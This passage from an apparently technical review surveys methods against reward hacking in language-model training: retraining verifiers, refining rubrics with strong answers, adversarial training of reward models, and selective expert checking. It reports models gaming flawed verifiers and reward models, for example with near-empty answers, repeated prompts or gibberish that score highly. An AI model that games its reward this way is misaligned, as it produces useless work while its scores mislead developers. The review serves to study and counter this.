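With the fixed verifier, the model ended up writing useless answers about 17 tokens long. Refitting the verifier on test results preserved most of the reward that direct testing achieved, with about a tenth as many tests. But even the run rewarded for true test results ended far below its peak, so reward hacking can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. Each condition was run with only one seed. The results also come from answers to the training problems, so they don't show how the models perform on new ones.

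Reddy and Karmakar had also predicted that the verifier's error on newly checked answers would warn of reward hacking, but it did not. The rank correlation between this error and the gap between proxy score and true reward was only 0.06.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains a maths verifier at every step. A rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the model's answers, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong result. The verifier then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The checker is suitable for picking correct solutions because, like the rule-based checkers described earlier, it rarely accepts a wrong answer, although it rejects many correct ones (37% in one test).

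Cooper reports less reward hacking than with a fixed verifier, but average accuracy rises by only 0.54% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its wrong examples come from rewriting solutions, not from the mistakes that the verifier currently scores highest, so it corrects those mistakes only if they resemble the rewritten solutions.

Developers can also retrain the verifier between complete training runs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with a 410-million-parameter answering model. In each round, a larger gold reward model compared pairs of answers from the latest model, and they trained a new proxy on these comparisons. Training has already made high-scoring answers common, so this method collects labels near the top of the old proxy's range without selecting for them.

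The fall in gold score shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest ones. Restarting each run from the original model was reliable, but models that continued from an earlier run often failed to recover from its overoptimisation.

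More frequent updates are also risky. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that training the two models against each other can be unstable, because the answering model has to optimise a reward that keeps changing.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

A rubric can fail at the top of its range because its criteria are too easy. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives an example in which two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20 under the initial rubric. Comparing the answers shows that only one calls for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. A refined rubric that includes this criterion, among other changes, gives them 25 and 22 out of 27.

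GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics automatically. It wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared the two highest-scoring answers from a pool and revised the rubric to capture their differences. Repeating this concentrates the revisions on the best answers in the pool.

They compared pairs of "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with pairs of "great" answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another condition, the great answers came from 16 different models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The table shows how often, on held-out prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

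| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great pairs from diverse models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Comparing one good pair with one great pair isolates the effect of answer quality, which added 3 to 4 points. The larger gains lower in the table also come partly from more rounds of revision. Over longer training on health and finance prompts, models trained with the initial rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. With four diverse pairs, performance stayed high until late in training and then declined, so refinement delayed overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

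Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers. Agreement rose from 40.3% for the initial rubrics to 42.2% with one good pair, 45.8% with one great pair and 49.2% with four great pairs. They counted ties as errors, so these figures don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Diverse pairs gave slightly lower agreement, 47.9%, but led to better models after training, so agreement doesn't fully predict the result of training.

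The same model family wrote the rubrics, graded the answers during training and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up so that disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge would not affect the comparison, but as a result the win rates can't reveal errors the family shares. For example, when they added Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the training data of an ordinary reward model, the win rate on health prompts rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria that experts wrote, did not improve.

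The refined rubrics improved HealthBench scores from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with four diverse pairs. On a similar finance benchmark, scores rose from 0.269 to 0.302. These gains are better evidence of real improvement than the win rates. But the method learns from excellent answers by other models, so it does not search for bad answers that the trained model has learned to make look good.

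### Training on adversarial answers

Adversarial training looks for such answers deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model, S₁, scores highly and another, S₂, scores very low. The attacking model maximises

$$S_1(x,y) - \lambda\,S_2(x,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad S_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

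where T(x) is the average S₁ score of ordinary answers to the prompt and λ is greater than 1.

The attack exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. When people compared the attack's answers with alternatives that the reward models scored lower, they preferred the alternatives in 79% to 100% of cases.

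Because the attack succeeded so often, Bukharin and colleagues did not need people to label the training data. They paired each answer from the attack with an ordinary one and marked the ordinary answer as better. After two rounds of adding about 1,000 such pairs and retraining the reward model from scratch, the attack no longer worked.

They then used the hardened reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 128 held-out prompts, the model's answers kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In their experiments with a gold reward model, the best result reached during training improved only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more attacking answers made results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar to one another.

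As with an ensemble, answers that fool both reward models escape detection. The experiments also help explain why the ensemble penalties described earlier have mixed results. Disagreement between two reward models correlated with quality at −0.70 on attacking answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones, so penalising disagreement on ordinary answers mostly adds noise.

Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this by making up to 512 small edits to a bad answer to try to make it outscore a good one. Training on a combination of attacks reduced the success rate of simple spelling and word edits from 93% to 63%. But replacing words with plausible alternatives still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, though it needed more edits.

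Tamber and colleagues also trained one model by reinforcement learning with the hardened reward model and compared it with another trained with the ordinary one. On prompts from two outside benchmarks, a Gemini judge preferred the model trained with the hardened version in 46% of comparisons and the other model in 40% to 43%; the rest were ties. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and it depends on a single judge. The model trained with the hardened version also stayed closer to its starting point. As Wan and colleagues observe, claims that a reward model resists hacking usually come from the people who built it, and that is true of both these studies.

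### When no sounder check is available

One objection to relabelling is that developers use learned verifiers because they lack a better check. Arunkumar and colleagues note that the true reward is usually unavailable for individual answers. A program can run code, but it can't determine whether a business plan is sound or an essay is insightful.

Slow but more reliable checks may be practical if only the top-scoring answers need them. If an expert takes ten minutes per answer, checking 30,000 answers would take 5,000 hours, but checking the top 300 would take only 50. The developer has to repeat these checks as the model changes.

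Checking fewer answers doesn't help if even experts can't judge them reliably, and the top band may contain the answers that are hardest to judge. Suppose half the answers in the band are wrong and the checker approves every correct one. If the checker also approves 10% of the wrong answers, 9% of the answers labelled correct are wrong. If the features that misled the verifier also mislead the checker, and it approves half of the wrong answers, that share rises to 33%. Retraining on those labels would train the verifier to keep giving high scores to the wrong answers the checker approved.

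An imperfect check can still be useful. In Reddy and Karmakar's reinforcement learning runs, labels from a language model gave about two thirds of the benefit of real test results, even though they differed from those results by 0.32 on average. For questions that nobody can settle immediately, they propose that the model state its conclusions as predictions with probabilities. A learned verifier would score the predictions at first, and the developer would retrain it once the results of an experiment or a forecast were known. They have not tested this outside programming, and the method would be slow to correct a verifier whose weaknesses a model can exploit within a few hundred training steps.
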